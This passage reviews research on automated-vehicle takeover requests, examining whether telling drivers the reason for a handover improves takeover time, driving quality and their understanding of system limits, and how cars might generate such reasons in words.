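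Liang and colleagues prefer the later point, because grasping the wheel is closer to a reflex and its timing hardly changes between situations. A chime may bring the driver's hands to the wheel whatever words come with it, so an experiment that measures only the time to first touch is unlikely to detect an effect of the words.

The average takeover time in 520 cases from earlier studies was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average was only 1.14 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a car that allows only the average time will not give them enough.

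Takeover quality is harder to define. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went but no agreed standard. One common indicator is the *time to collision*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Others include the smallest gap, how hard the driver brakes and how much the steering angle varies.

These indicators can rank the same two drivers differently. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind a lorry travelling at a constant speed, and is closing at 10 metres a second. One driver brakes gently at once, while the other waits a second and then brakes twice as hard.

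| | Brakes gently at once | Brakes harder a second later |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Shortest time to collision | 3.9 s | 3.0 s |
| Smallest gap | 15 m | 17.5 m |

The first driver does better on takeover time, comfort and time to collision, but ends up closer to the lorry. Researchers have also disagreed about how to judge a takeover from such measures. Liang and colleagues report that Gold and colleagues treated a long time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, while Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

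### What else affects a takeover?

Liang and colleagues list 23 factors that affect takeover time, and divide them into the demands of the situation, such as traffic, and the capability of the driver. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over on a nearly empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Response time also depends on the form of the alert. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request and 1.88 seconds when the seat or wheel also vibrated.

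The time budget affects both how quickly and how well drivers take over. The table shows four of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, each of which tested several time budgets.

| Speed | Time budgets | Average takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

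Drivers generally take over more slowly when they have more time to do so, although two other experiments on the list found almost no change or a slight fall in takeover time. With more time, they also tend to drive more steadily and crash less often, so a slower takeover can be better. Beyond about ten seconds, extra time does little to improve safety, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

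Liang and colleagues also calculated how much time remained after the takeover in the time budgets that researchers had recommended. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, which left 6.00 seconds. If a reason affects driving at all, it probably does so in those six seconds, when the driver is holding the wheel and deciding what to do.

How the car and driver interact before the takeover request may also matter. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, concludes from a literature review that their interaction during automated driving affects drivers' performance beyond the takeover itself.

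All of this makes it hard to isolate the effect of a few words. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the standard deviation of takeover times between drivers is typically about a second. An experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-second difference. None of the experiments on reasons described below had that many, though some needed fewer people because they tested each person with every version.

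### Do reasons make drivers react sooner?

Colley and colleagues showed a construction site to online viewers who had no controls, so evidence of how drivers react has to come from other experiments. *Autonomous Driving*, by Walch, Lange and colleagues, describes an early test at Ulm University in 2015 in which the car gave a reason during the handover. Thirty people aged 20 to 36 watched television clips on a side screen while a simulated car drove towards a bank of fog at 80 km/h. To keep their attention on the clips, the researchers asked questions about them and offered a prize for the most correct answers.

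In one version, the car announced "Caution: Fog" six seconds before the fog and, two seconds later, asked the driver to take over. In the other two, it only asked the driver to take over, either four or six seconds before the fog. Each person drove all three versions. The fog hid a clear road, a broken-down car or a sharp curve.

Drivers took the wheel reliably later after the fog alert than after either request without a reason. But Walch and colleagues measured from the first warning, and the fog alert did not ask drivers to act until two seconds later. A driver who waited for the request and then took the wheel within a second would have a recorded time of up to three seconds. The delay may therefore come from placing the request after the reason, not from the reason itself.

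Drivers did not rate the warning that mentioned fog as reliably more comfortable either. Apparently 17 of the 30 preferred it, while six preferred a bare request. (The paper prints 58.67%, which is impossible with 30 people and brings the total above 100%, so the figure is probably 56.67%.) Walch and colleagues suggest that the reason had little effect because everyone could already see the fog. The warnings also covered part of the driver's view, for four seconds with the fog warning and two with the others.

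The clearest evidence that reasons speed up takeovers comes from *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 31 people with an average age of about 23 travelled along a simulated highway towards an accident. A message appeared 103 metres, or about seven seconds, before the accident. Half the messages started with "An accident ahead". Each message also stated either the benefit of slowing down, as in "slowing down = fewer collisions", or the harm of not slowing down.

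Drivers who learned about the accident took control in about 1.7 seconds instead of 2.5, a difference of 0.88 seconds before rounding (p = 0.02). Describing collisions as a loss instead of a gain irritated drivers more but did not change how quickly they took over.

However, the two conditions differed in more than the wording. Zhang and colleagues report that in the condition without the reason, an experimenter pressed the brake as the message appeared, to imitate a car that slows down by itself. Drivers have less need to hurry when the car is already slowing, so the braking could explain the longer times. The printed statistics also appear to have been calculated as if 124 different people had made the 124 drives, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The drivers had nothing else to do and faced an empty road, so the experiment shows little about drivers who have been reading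 e-mail.

*The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design* (Xie and Yuan, 2024) found a similar trend with 20 drivers. The simulated car approached a maintenance site on a motorway and asked the driver to take over less than six seconds before it would have crashed. The instrument panel showed one of three amounts of information, based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The shortest gave basic facts, such as the system's state and nearby traffic. The next added an explanation of the car's behaviour and an analysis of the hazard, and the longest also recommended an action.

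Average reaction time fell with each addition, from 5.0 to 4.5 to 4.2 seconds. With a budget of six seconds, that leaves almost two seconds to avoid the obstacle instead of one. But Xie and Yuan write that they presented the versions "in turn". If everyone received them in the same order, practice could explain the whole trend.

Lights can also speed up reactions. Sadeghian Borojeni, Chuang and colleagues (2016), in *Assisting drivers with ambient take-over requests in highly automated driving*, tested light displays in drivers' peripheral vision. When the lights also conveyed information about the situation, drivers reacted sooner and kept a longer time to collision, without a higher workload. Whether the lights moved made no difference. Lights cannot state a cause as a sentence can, so this result supports the idea that drivers benefit from knowing where to look or what to do, whether or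 not they know why the car handed over control.

### Do they drive better afterwards?

Reasons seem to help more with what drivers do after they take the wheel. The best-designed test of this used hazards that drivers could not yet see. In *Effective cues for accelerating young drivers' time to transfer control*, Wright, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) divided 57 young drivers into five groups, all of which went through the same six scenes. Four groups rode in an automated car, did another task that took their eyes off the road, and then heard a spoken cue that control was coming back to them. The fifth drove manually throughout and heard no cue.

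The cues ranged from a general "take over control" to specific ones such as "crosswalk ahead". Drivers who heard a description of surroundings likely to contain a hazard were more inclined to slow down in the last four seconds than those given a general cue. They also did better than drivers whose cue identified the hazard itself. Wherever drivers were more likely to glance towards the hidden hazard, they were also more likely to slow down.

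Warnings that named the danger helped drivers less than warnings that named the place. A plausible explanation is that "crosswalk ahead" tells drivers where to look and lets them work out what might appear there, while a warning that names only the threat leaves them to search the whole scene. Xie and Yuan describe a related experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, in which highlighting an obstacle with a sphere did not improve drivers' decisions and caused unnecessary braking.

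Wright's cues describe the road ahead, which may be quite different from the reason the car is handing over. In Walch's experiment, the sharp curve lay 50 metres inside the fog and became visible only from about 30 metres, or 1.35 seconds at 80 km/h. The warning "Caution: Fog" correctly stated why the car was handing over but did not mention the curve. Drivers rated their ability to handle the curve safely at 3.90 out of 7, compared with 5.47 for the broken-down car, which they could recognise from far away. Walch and colleagues suggest that the car could use its map or sensors to add information such as the curve.

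The same problem arises at the roadworks in the motorway example. "Lane markings not visible" explains the handover, but "Lane shifts left" may be more useful to the driver.

Fu, Zou and Tan (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interpretable Information Types on Driver's Situational Awareness*, tested a reason much like the one in that example. Their simulated Level 3 car, travelling at 50 km/h, failed to detect the lane lines 100 to 150 metres before a city junction. Each of 20 drivers experienced four versions of the takeover request: a bare "Take over", the reason for the failure, its outcome (what the car could no longer do), and both the reason and the outcome. Drivers then had to turn left, turn right or go straight on, following a route on the car's central screen. The researchers counted a takeover as successful if the driver went the correct way.

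| Message | Successful takeovers | Self-rated situation awareness compared with bare request |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 4 of 20 | – |
| Reason | 7 of 20 | 3.75 points higher |
| Outcome | 14 of 20 | 5.05 points higher |
| Reason and outcome | 18 of 20 | 5.65 points higher |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be chance. Drivers who received only the reason did no better than guessing, which would succeed about a third of the time with three possible directions. They had only three more successes than drivers who received no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance, although Fu and colleagues write that the reason improved takeover performance.

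The test is also a weak measure of safety. A driver who brakes smoothly, checks the mirrors and then misses the turning would fail. The route was on the same screen as the message, so a message that kept drivers looking at the screen could raise the score while taking their eyes off the road. The awareness scores are drivers' own ratings, and drivers who have just read an explanation will probably say they understood more.

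In Xie and Yuan's experiment, 12 of 20 drivers succeeded with the basic facts, 16 with the explanation added, and 18 with the recommended action added as well. Only the first increase shows the effect of giving a reason, and it is not statistically reliable. Even if no driver did worse with the explanation, a gain of four drivers gives p = 0.125. The recommended action helped drivers with less than five years' experience but made little difference to the others, who presumably already knew what to do. Drivers followed the advice in 95% of cases.

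### Steadier steering without a faster start

*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) reports the largest and most recent of these experiments, a Level 3 simulator study with 64 people. It compared a basic interface with one that gave explanations before, during and after the takeover. Some takeovers were planned and others came without warning.

The explanatory interface did not significantly shorten takeover time for either planned (p = 0.295) or unplanned takeovers (p = 0.340). After taking over, however, drivers who had it steered more steadily, with 58% less deviation in steering angle and 46% less in the car's sideways speed (both p < 0.001). They also rated trust and perceived safety more than 1.4 standard deviations higher in every phase. This means the average driver with explanations trusted the car more than about 92% of drivers without them did.

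The lack of an effect on time is weaker evidence than the effect on steering. If each interface had half the participants, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it might have missed a benefit of half a second. Steadier steering is usually good, but a driver who has to swerve around an obstacle will score worse on steadiness than one who fails to react to it. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have worked by calibrating trust, but higher trust in every phase does not by itself show that trust was better calibrated.

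The explanatory interface also changed several things at once, so drivers may have steered better because they learned the reason for the takeover, knew beforehand what to expect, or received information after the takeover while they were adjusting to manual driving.

The table sets out what each experiment found about reasons or similar information.

| Study | People | Takeover time | Takeover quality | Situation awareness |
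|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walch and colleagues | 30 | Longer, counted from the first alert | Similar share of drivers braked | – |
| Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues | – | Shorter | Longer time to collision | – |
| Wright and colleagues | 57 | – | More slowing when the cue described the surroundings | More glances at hidden hazards |
| Fu and colleagues | 20 | – | More correct turns, mainly when the message gave the outcome | Higher self-ratings |
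| Xie and Yuan | 20 | 5.0, 4.5 and 4.2 s | 12, 16 and 18 successes | Better with the fullest version |
| Zhang and colleagues | 31 | 0.88 s shorter, perhaps because of the braking | – | – |
| *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* | 64 | No reliable difference | Steering deviation 58% lower | – |

### Why a quick takeover may not be a good one

A driver can respond to the chime and "Take over" before understanding the reason for the request, so the measured takeover time may end before the driver uses the words "lane markings not visible". The reason can still affect whether the driver then slows down, holds the lane or looks for a new line to follow. This would explain why the explanatory interface changed steering but not takeover time.

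A driver who knows that the road is clear and only the lane markings are missing may also choose to look around before steering. A driver startled by an unexplained alarm may grab the wheel and brake sooner, so an experimenter who measured only reaction time would rate that driver higher.

Driver behavior after a takeover can also be measured on real roads. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They reviewed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or followed another car, and excluded those where the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

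In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the danger grew after the driver took over, with the time to collision falling lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

Their formula for the change in time to collision explains why:

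$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Here *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed. The time to collision starts to rise only when *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. In the lorry example, that threshold is 2.5 m/s² at first. The driver who braked at once, at 2 m/s², was below it, so the time to collision went on falling for about another 1.1 seconds. By the time the other driver braked, the threshold had risen to 3.3 m/s², but that driver braked at 4 m/s², so the time to collision rose immediately. How hard drivers brake depends on how they judge the situation, and a good reason could improve that judgement without changing when they first press the pedal.

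### Many drivers take over unasked

All the experiments on reasons assume that the car asks the driver to take over and the driver responds, which may not hold on today's roads. Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching, and many take over because they dislike what the car is doing. A cue that shows what triggered a takeover request cannot help these drivers if they never receive a request.

Wang and Zhou found that drivers had started to brake or steer before the system switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved either action. This is a poor measure of how often drivers act on their own initiative, because the system often switches off because the driver presses the brake, and the typical driver acted only 0.08 seconds before it switched off. The figure also doesn't separate drivers who had just received a warning from those who had not.

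Wang and Zhou's analysis of why drivers step in is more informative. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to estimate how a person would have handled the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. Each extra 0.01 per second in the ratio of closing speed to gap, which at 50 metres means closing 0.5 metres a second faster, went with about 20% higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second.

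These drivers apparently expected the car to brake and saw that it did not. To help them, a message would have to come before they intervene, while they are still unsure whether the car will cope. "Slowing for vehicle ahead" might prevent an unnecessary takeover, and if it didn't appear, drivers might realize they needed to take over. No experiment described here tested either effect.

A car that has not detected the vehicle ahead cannot give it as a reason to take over, and this is when the driver most needs a reason. In 97 of the 749 safety-critical takeovers that Wang and Zhou reviewed, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. They could not tell which component was responsible.

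The objection is weaker at Level 3. A driver who is reading e-mail will not notice that the car is closing too fast, so they depend on the request to take over, except when the system fails without issuing one. The simulator experiments therefore fit Level 3 cars better than Level 2 cars. To test whether reasons help Level 2 drivers, experimenters could leave out the request and see whether drivers step in at the right moments.

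## Do reasons teach drivers where the system fails?

A car can request a takeover only when its software detects a problem. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* lists three ways detection can fail: the system malfunctions, it reaches a limit that it does not monitor, or it misses or misclassifies something on the road. On the motorway with the missing lines, detection could fail if the car mistook a mark left by scraped paint for a lane line and followed it. Only a driver who knows that the car steers by painted lines would then be likely to look up in time.

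Some evidence suggests that drivers who know a system's limits act sooner. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020) describes a simulator study of 78 drivers using adaptive cruise control. Half received detailed information about its limits and answered 93% of questions about it correctly, compared with 66% for the others. In three events, the system failed to respond to a hazard: a work zone, a slow motorcycle and a car ahead that was out of line. Among the drivers who switched the system off, the informed ones did so sooner and kept further from the hazard. Collisions were rare but more frequent among the less informed drivers. However, the researchers used a screening questionnaire to assign people to the groups, so the groups may have differed from the start.

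### Thirteen learning trials and a silent failure

In *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a car can teach drivers its limits by explaining its takeover requests. In Japan, 45 people aged 22 to 28 who had never used an automated car sat in a simulated Level 3 car travelling at 80 km/h. The car could not handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. Ten seconds before reaching either limit, it asked the driver to take over.

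Each of three groups of fifteen heard a different message:

- The first heard "Take over!" twice, which took two seconds.
- The second heard a trigger cue, "Sharp curve, take over!" or "Thick fog, take over!", also twice, in four seconds.
- The third heard the same cue and later a ten-second reason explanation. For fog, it was that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when it is impossible to see more than 40 metres ahead.

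The explanation began five seconds after the driver switched the automation back on. Drivers in this group did that about 35 seconds after taking over, so they heard the reason about 40 seconds after the takeover, when they had probably settled.

Everyone had first read a manual that gave both thresholds, which the researchers had hidden among other limits that never came up, such as icy roads and tunnel entrances. The experiment therefore shows what messages on the road add to a manual drivers have just read.

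The drivers then went through fourteen trials in the same order:

| Trials | Fog | Road | Takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 9 | Thin | Curve, radius 160–180 m | Yes, for the curve |
| 2, 4, 8 | Thin | Curve, radius 280–330 m | No |
| 3, 5, 7 | Thick | Curve, radius 290–320 m | Yes, for the fog |
| 10 | None | Curve, radius 150 m | Yes, for the curve |
| 11 | Thick | Straight | Yes, for the fog |
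| 12 | None | Curve, radius 330 m | No |
| 13 | Thin | Straight | No |
| 14 | None | Curve, radius 150 m | No, although the car could not handle the curve |

The first nine trials combined fog with a curve, so a driver who heard only "Take over!" could not easily tell which had caused the request. In the last trial, the silent failure, the car approached a sharp curve in clear weather without issuing a takeover request, and the automation switched off when it reached its limit. If the driver did nothing, the car hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

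Geometry explains why the driver had so little time. A car that continues straight ahead where the road bends with radius *R* is off its path, after *s* metres, by roughly

$$d \approx \frac{s^2}{2R}$$

In 1.5 seconds at 80 km/h the car covers 33 metres. With a radius of 150 metres, *d* is 3.7 metres, about the width of a lane. To be safe, a driver had to notice the curve beforehand and know that the car could not take it. A road sign ahead gave the curvature, so a driver who remembered the threshold could compare the two.

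### Earlier takeovers and fewer collisions

| Message | Median comprehension score (out of 13) | Took over before shutdown | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over!" | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Trigger cue | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Trigger cue and reason explanation | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Going by the printed statistics, drivers who had heard reasons took over about 2.4 seconds earlier, on average, than those who had heard only "Take over!", and about 1.7 seconds earlier than those who had heard cues. At 80 km/h, a car travels 54 and 37 metres in those times. The first difference is statistically significant (p = 0.005) but the second is not (p = 0.070), so it is uncertain whether the reason explanation improved on the cue. For an 80% chance of detecting a 1.7-second difference, the researchers would have needed about 30 people in each group, twice as many as they had.

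The collision results are open to the same doubt. Across all three groups, the number of collisions depended on the message (p = 0.044). But comparing one collision with the cue group's six gives a p-value of about 0.08, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

The cue by itself raised comprehension scores but made little difference in the silent failure, where only one more driver took over in time and one fewer collided. This result fits the idea that a cue directs attention during a takeover, while an explanation heard afterwards corrects the driver's mental model. It also counts against the worry that drivers who are used to hearing reasons will take silence to mean that all is well. However, these drivers had heard only eight requests in one session, and a month of reliable requests might make them more complacent.

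Workload did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.427), but the drivers filled in the questionnaire only once, at the end, and had nothing to do in the car except drive or watch.

### What did the drivers learn?

In the comprehension test, participants read the visibility and curve radius of each of the thirteen learning trials and judged whether the car could drive itself. Because the car had handed over control in eight of the thirteen, answering "No" every time would score 8. The group that heard only "Take over!" had a median score of 9, so many of them had apparently learned little from the manual and the thirteen trials.

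The other groups' scores are harder to interpret. The test used the same words as the trigger cues, such as "thick fog" and "sharp curve", so a driver could answer correctly by matching words. Drivers in the third group had also heard each threshold four times. A high score therefore shows that they remembered the limits, but they may not have understood them well enough to predict what the car would do in heavy rain or on a road with worn lines. No trial had a curve between 180 and 280 metres, so drivers could learn that sharp curves are a problem without needing the 230-metre figure.

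The silent failure was not a new situation either, because it repeated trial 10 without the request. Matsuo and colleagues did not test a silent failure in fog, or one caused by a limit that drivers had only read about.

They also gave the comprehension test after the silent failure, when fourteen drivers had just hit a guardrail on a sharp curve. Thirteen of them were in the two groups without reason explanations, and the crash may have taught them something about the system. If so, the test understates how much more the third group had learned. The order also makes it harder to interpret the finding that drivers with higher scores tended to take over earlier (a correlation of 0.35). The researchers warn that this correlation does not show that understanding caused the earlier takeovers.

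Still, this is better evidence of learning than the self-rated understanding that Körber, Prasch and Bengler measured.

The result also agrees with a smaller pilot by the same team. *Enhancing the Driver's Comprehension of ADS's System Limitations* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared "Take over!" with the cue and reason together, with ten people in each group. Median comprehension was 8 with the bare request and 13 with the reason, and the drivers who had heard reasons took over reliably earlier in the silent failure. Five drivers collided in the bare-request group and one in the other. The abstract describes this fall in collisions as significant, but the paper's own test does not support that (p = 0.141). The pilot had no cue-only group, so the researchers added one in the larger experiment.

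The participants in both experiments had no other task, and those in the pilot were asked to look ahead, so they could see the curve coming. This limits how well the results apply to Level 3, where a driver who is reading e-mail may know exactly which curves the car can't take and still not notice one. The participants were also all in their twenties, and nobody tested them again weeks later to see what they remembered.

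### Teaching the limits before the first drive

Manufacturers could instead explain the limits before the driver sets off. Itoh, in *Effects of system information on drivers’ behavior in transition*, describes a simulator study with 100 drivers, half of them aged 50 or under and half 60 or over. They did a visual search task while a Level 3 car drove. Each driver received one of five amounts of information:

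1. The system drives itself on expressways.
2. The driver may sometimes have to take over.
3. The takeover message looks like this.
4. Here are some examples of situations that require a takeover.
5. Here is every such situation that you may meet.

In *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?*, Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2021) compared levels of explanation, each of which included the information in the levels before it. They report that explaining the takeover request cut response time at the first request from 5.48 to 3.62 seconds, and that examples raised the rate of successful takeovers from 55% to 95%. Drivers who received a few typical examples did better than those who received the full list, even in situations the examples had not covered. A long list is probably harder to remember, which is also a reason to explain limits one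 at a time as they come up.

The advantage of advance instruction shrank as drivers experienced more requests, but it did not disappear. Matsuo and colleagues attribute this to drivers forgetting what they had read. But Itoh found that experience improved takeovers in some groups, so part of the gap may have closed because the less informed drivers caught up. When a lane closure hidden behind a vehicle ahead occurred a second time, drivers in every group handled it better.

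How the instructions describe a limit also matters. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2020), in *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*, gave some novices a functional description, such as that the system does not work when it cannot sense the lines, and gave others a description of a scene, such as deep fog. The four groups of 24 people also differed in how explicitly the instructions warned that an alert might not appear. Drivers who had read about scenes intervened safely 95% of the time and reacted in 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 88% and 2.3 seconds for those who had read about functions.

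This casts doubt on the hope that "This car steers by painted lines" will prepare a driver for snow as well as roadworks. Unlike the description of fog, the functional description in principle covered the faded lines and heavy snow that came up later. Yet drivers apparently found it difficult to work out from the function when they would have to act, and the researchers found that they tended to rely too much on the automation. A reason explanation may need to give both the condition and the function it affects, as in Matsuo's message, which mentions the fog and the difficulty with lanes.

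The benefits of instruction also appeared in a real Level 3 car on a test track. Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver’s roles*, studied 32 younger and 24 older drivers. Some learned only that they might have to take over. Others also learned what the request meant and read examples of situations that cause one. SIP-adus' *Human Factor / Experimental Demonstration / HMI*, a report from a Japanese government research programme, gives the number who avoided each obstacle:

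| Drivers | Obstacle | Told only that a takeover was possible | Also told about the request and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age 37 | Roadworks | 2 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Average age 37 | Broken-down vehicle | 1 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Average age 71 | Roadworks | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Average age 71 | Broken-down vehicle | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The better-informed drivers had learned about the request display as well as the examples, so the examples may not explain all of their advantage. When one company repeated the test and explained the display to both groups, 5 of 14 drivers with examples avoided the obstacle, compared with 2 of 13 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the advantage may have come from recognising the request, which doesn't help when the system fails without making one.

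### Do drivers remember?

Advance instruction reaches few drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) reports that most neither seek nor receive formal instruction and learn mainly by trial and error. Explanations during use would reach these drivers. Trial and error without explanations seems to teach less than manual-based training. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) describes a study by Carney and colleagues in which owners who had used adaptive cruise control for six months knew less about it, and took over more slowly, than newcomers who had received training based on an owner's manual.

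Drivers who do read the manual may forget some of it. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 people read the manual for adaptive cruise control and then drive the same route ten times over two months. Limits the drivers never experienced tended to disappear from their mental models. The researchers recommend periodic reminders, for instance from a tutoring system in the car.

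Reason explanations like those Matsuo tested would only partly provide such reminders. The car explains a limit after the driver has encountered it, but Beggiato's drivers forgot the limits they had not encountered. Someone who commutes on a well-kept motorway might hear about roadworks every week and never about snow. To remind drivers of these other limits, the car would have to mention ones that had not recently caused a takeover, such as snow at the start of winter.

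DeGuzman's own results suggest slower forgetting. She and a colleague showed 61 people a short video about either the limits of Level 2 systems or the driver's responsibility to keep watching. At least four weeks later, knowledge of the limits had not changed significantly in either group. But they did not test that knowledge before the videos, so it is unclear how much there was to forget. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) also found, in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, that the video about limits at first left people more inclined to expect the system to fail where it would actually work.

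### Knowing a limit and acting on it

Drivers who remember a system's limits well may still not change what they do. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (2025) describes two experiments with 60 people each. Every kind of training improved knowledge, and training with feedback improved it most, but none led to significantly better decisions about switching the systems off where they would not work reliably. DeGuzman also cites a test-track study by Victor and colleagues in which 30% of drivers hit a stationary inflatable car despite classroom training on the system's limits and reminders to watch the road. Many of them had trusted or expected their own car to cope.

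In a simulator study of Level 2 driving, training about responsibility reduced long glances at another task and led drivers to take over sooner in possible conflicts, but training about the system's limits did not. At Level 3, telling people to keep watching would defeat the purpose of the system, so drivers have to rely more on knowing its limits.

Matsuo's drivers may have acted on their knowledge because they had practised. They had taken over at four sharp curves in the same session and heard the reason after each one. The AAA experiments and the Victor study mostly taught people first and tested them later, without pairing each event with an explanation. Showing how much the pairing matters would require comparing the two methods on the same limits, with a silent failure some weeks later.

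Some failures follow no rule that a driver could learn. In one experiment described in Itoh's slides, the car overlooked a traffic cone lying in its lane. Many drivers failed to respond properly, whether their instructions had covered functions or scenes. The instructions had not explained when the car might miss an object.

For such cases, a continuous display may help more than a reason. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed 48 drivers of a simulated Level 2 car to six silent failures each. Depending on the group, a head-up display showed boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, both or neither. When the car missed a pedestrian, the box was absent or the path ran straight through the person. The boxes improved situation awareness most, and the path increased trust most. The researchers' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers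 by improving awareness. But drivers can notice a missing box only if they are already looking at the road.

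## How does a car turn a scene into a reason in words?

In most of the experiments, researchers had programmed the fog, the curve or the missing lane lines themselves, so they could write the messages in advance. A car on a public road has to produce a message such as "Lane markings not visible" from its own sensor data, often on roads where its makers have never tested it. Engineers can write fixed rules for this, train decision trees on recorded drives, score how well camera images match a list of written descriptions, or have a language model compose the sentence.

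We can compare these methods using one scene. A car is driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h, with a row of cones and a road crew on its right. Lorries have worn the white line beside the cones until its contrast with the road has dropped from 5 to 1, and in places the line disappears.

### Rules on monitored limits

In the simplest method, software continuously measures a few quantities, each with a limit and a fixed phrase. The fog and curve limits in this table come from the simulated car that Matsuo and colleagues used. The other two are invented.

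| Quantity | Limit | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-line confidence score (0 to 1) | Below 0.5 for half a second | "Lane markings not visible" |
| Distance to roadworks on the map | Under 500 m | "Road construction ahead" |
| Visibility | Below 40 m | "Thick fog" |
| Radius of the next curve | Under 230 m | "Sharp curve" |

As the paint fades, the lane-line score falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Once it has stayed below 0.5 for half a second, the rule selects the first phrase and the car plays a recording of it. The wait stops a single worn patch from triggering a message, but the car travels 18 metres in that time. Super Cruise seems to rely partly on a similar threshold, since it hands back control when the map shows half a kilometre left before a freeway ends.

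Makers can test every phrase on drivers before they sell the car, and an engineer investigating a complaint can compare the logged value with the limit. But the car has phrases only for the limits its engineers anticipated, and they must also decide what happens when two rules apply at once. Beside the cones, the map entry and the low lane-line score may both trigger a message. If the map has priority, the driver hears "Road construction ahead", although the worn paint is the problem.

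No sensor in the car directly measures some conditions, such as roadworks. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, built rules for such cases with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. For each frame from a front camera, they scored a phrase such as "road work ahead" and a neutral one such as "a road with nothing unusual". They raised a flag when the first score exceeded the second by more than a set limit. They tested this on about 200 videos of road hazards and a similar amount of ordinary driving.

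The periods that the system flagged as roadworks overlapped by only 38% with the periods when roadworks were present. For low visibility, the overlap was 67%. The researchers chose the score limits that worked best on these same videos, so results on new roads would probably be worse. When any of seven hazard labels could trigger a warning, only 34% of the ordinary clips passed without one. Also requiring a general "hazard" score to pass its limit raised this to 70%, while the share of hazard clips that the system detected fell only from 96% to 92%. But a driver would still get a false warning in three of every ten ordinary clips, and would soon mute the system.

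The results also depended heavily on the wording of the captions. When Greer and colleagues replaced the roadworks pair with "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard", which most people would consider equivalent to the original captions, their combined measure of hits and false alarms fell from 0.564 to 0.305.

### Decision trees that produce a commentary

A decision tree is a series of questions about a scene. Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer leads to a predicted action. The answers can serve as reasons for the action. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* after studying how a person explains driving.

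In one study, an advanced driving instructor drove a research car through London while speaking his thoughts aloud, a training technique known as commentary driving. The researchers analysed three one-hour videos, which contained 87 stops, 31 lane changes to the right and 29 to the left. The instructor usually announced what he had noticed and then what he planned to do, sometimes with the road rule that applied. Once the car was moving steadily, he made general remarks. He described other road users by their type, action and position, and when there were many, he picked out the most relevant. He also described what would have happened otherwise, for example that trying to pass a bus would have left him stuck behind another vehicle.

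To imitate this, the researchers turned annotated video into a table with one row per frame. Each row gave the most influential road user in the car's own lane, in the oncoming lane and in the neighbouring lane, along with the traffic light and the car's next planned move. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, learned from 2,755 rows to predict whether the car would stop, move on, or change lanes to the left or right. The system then built a sentence in four steps:

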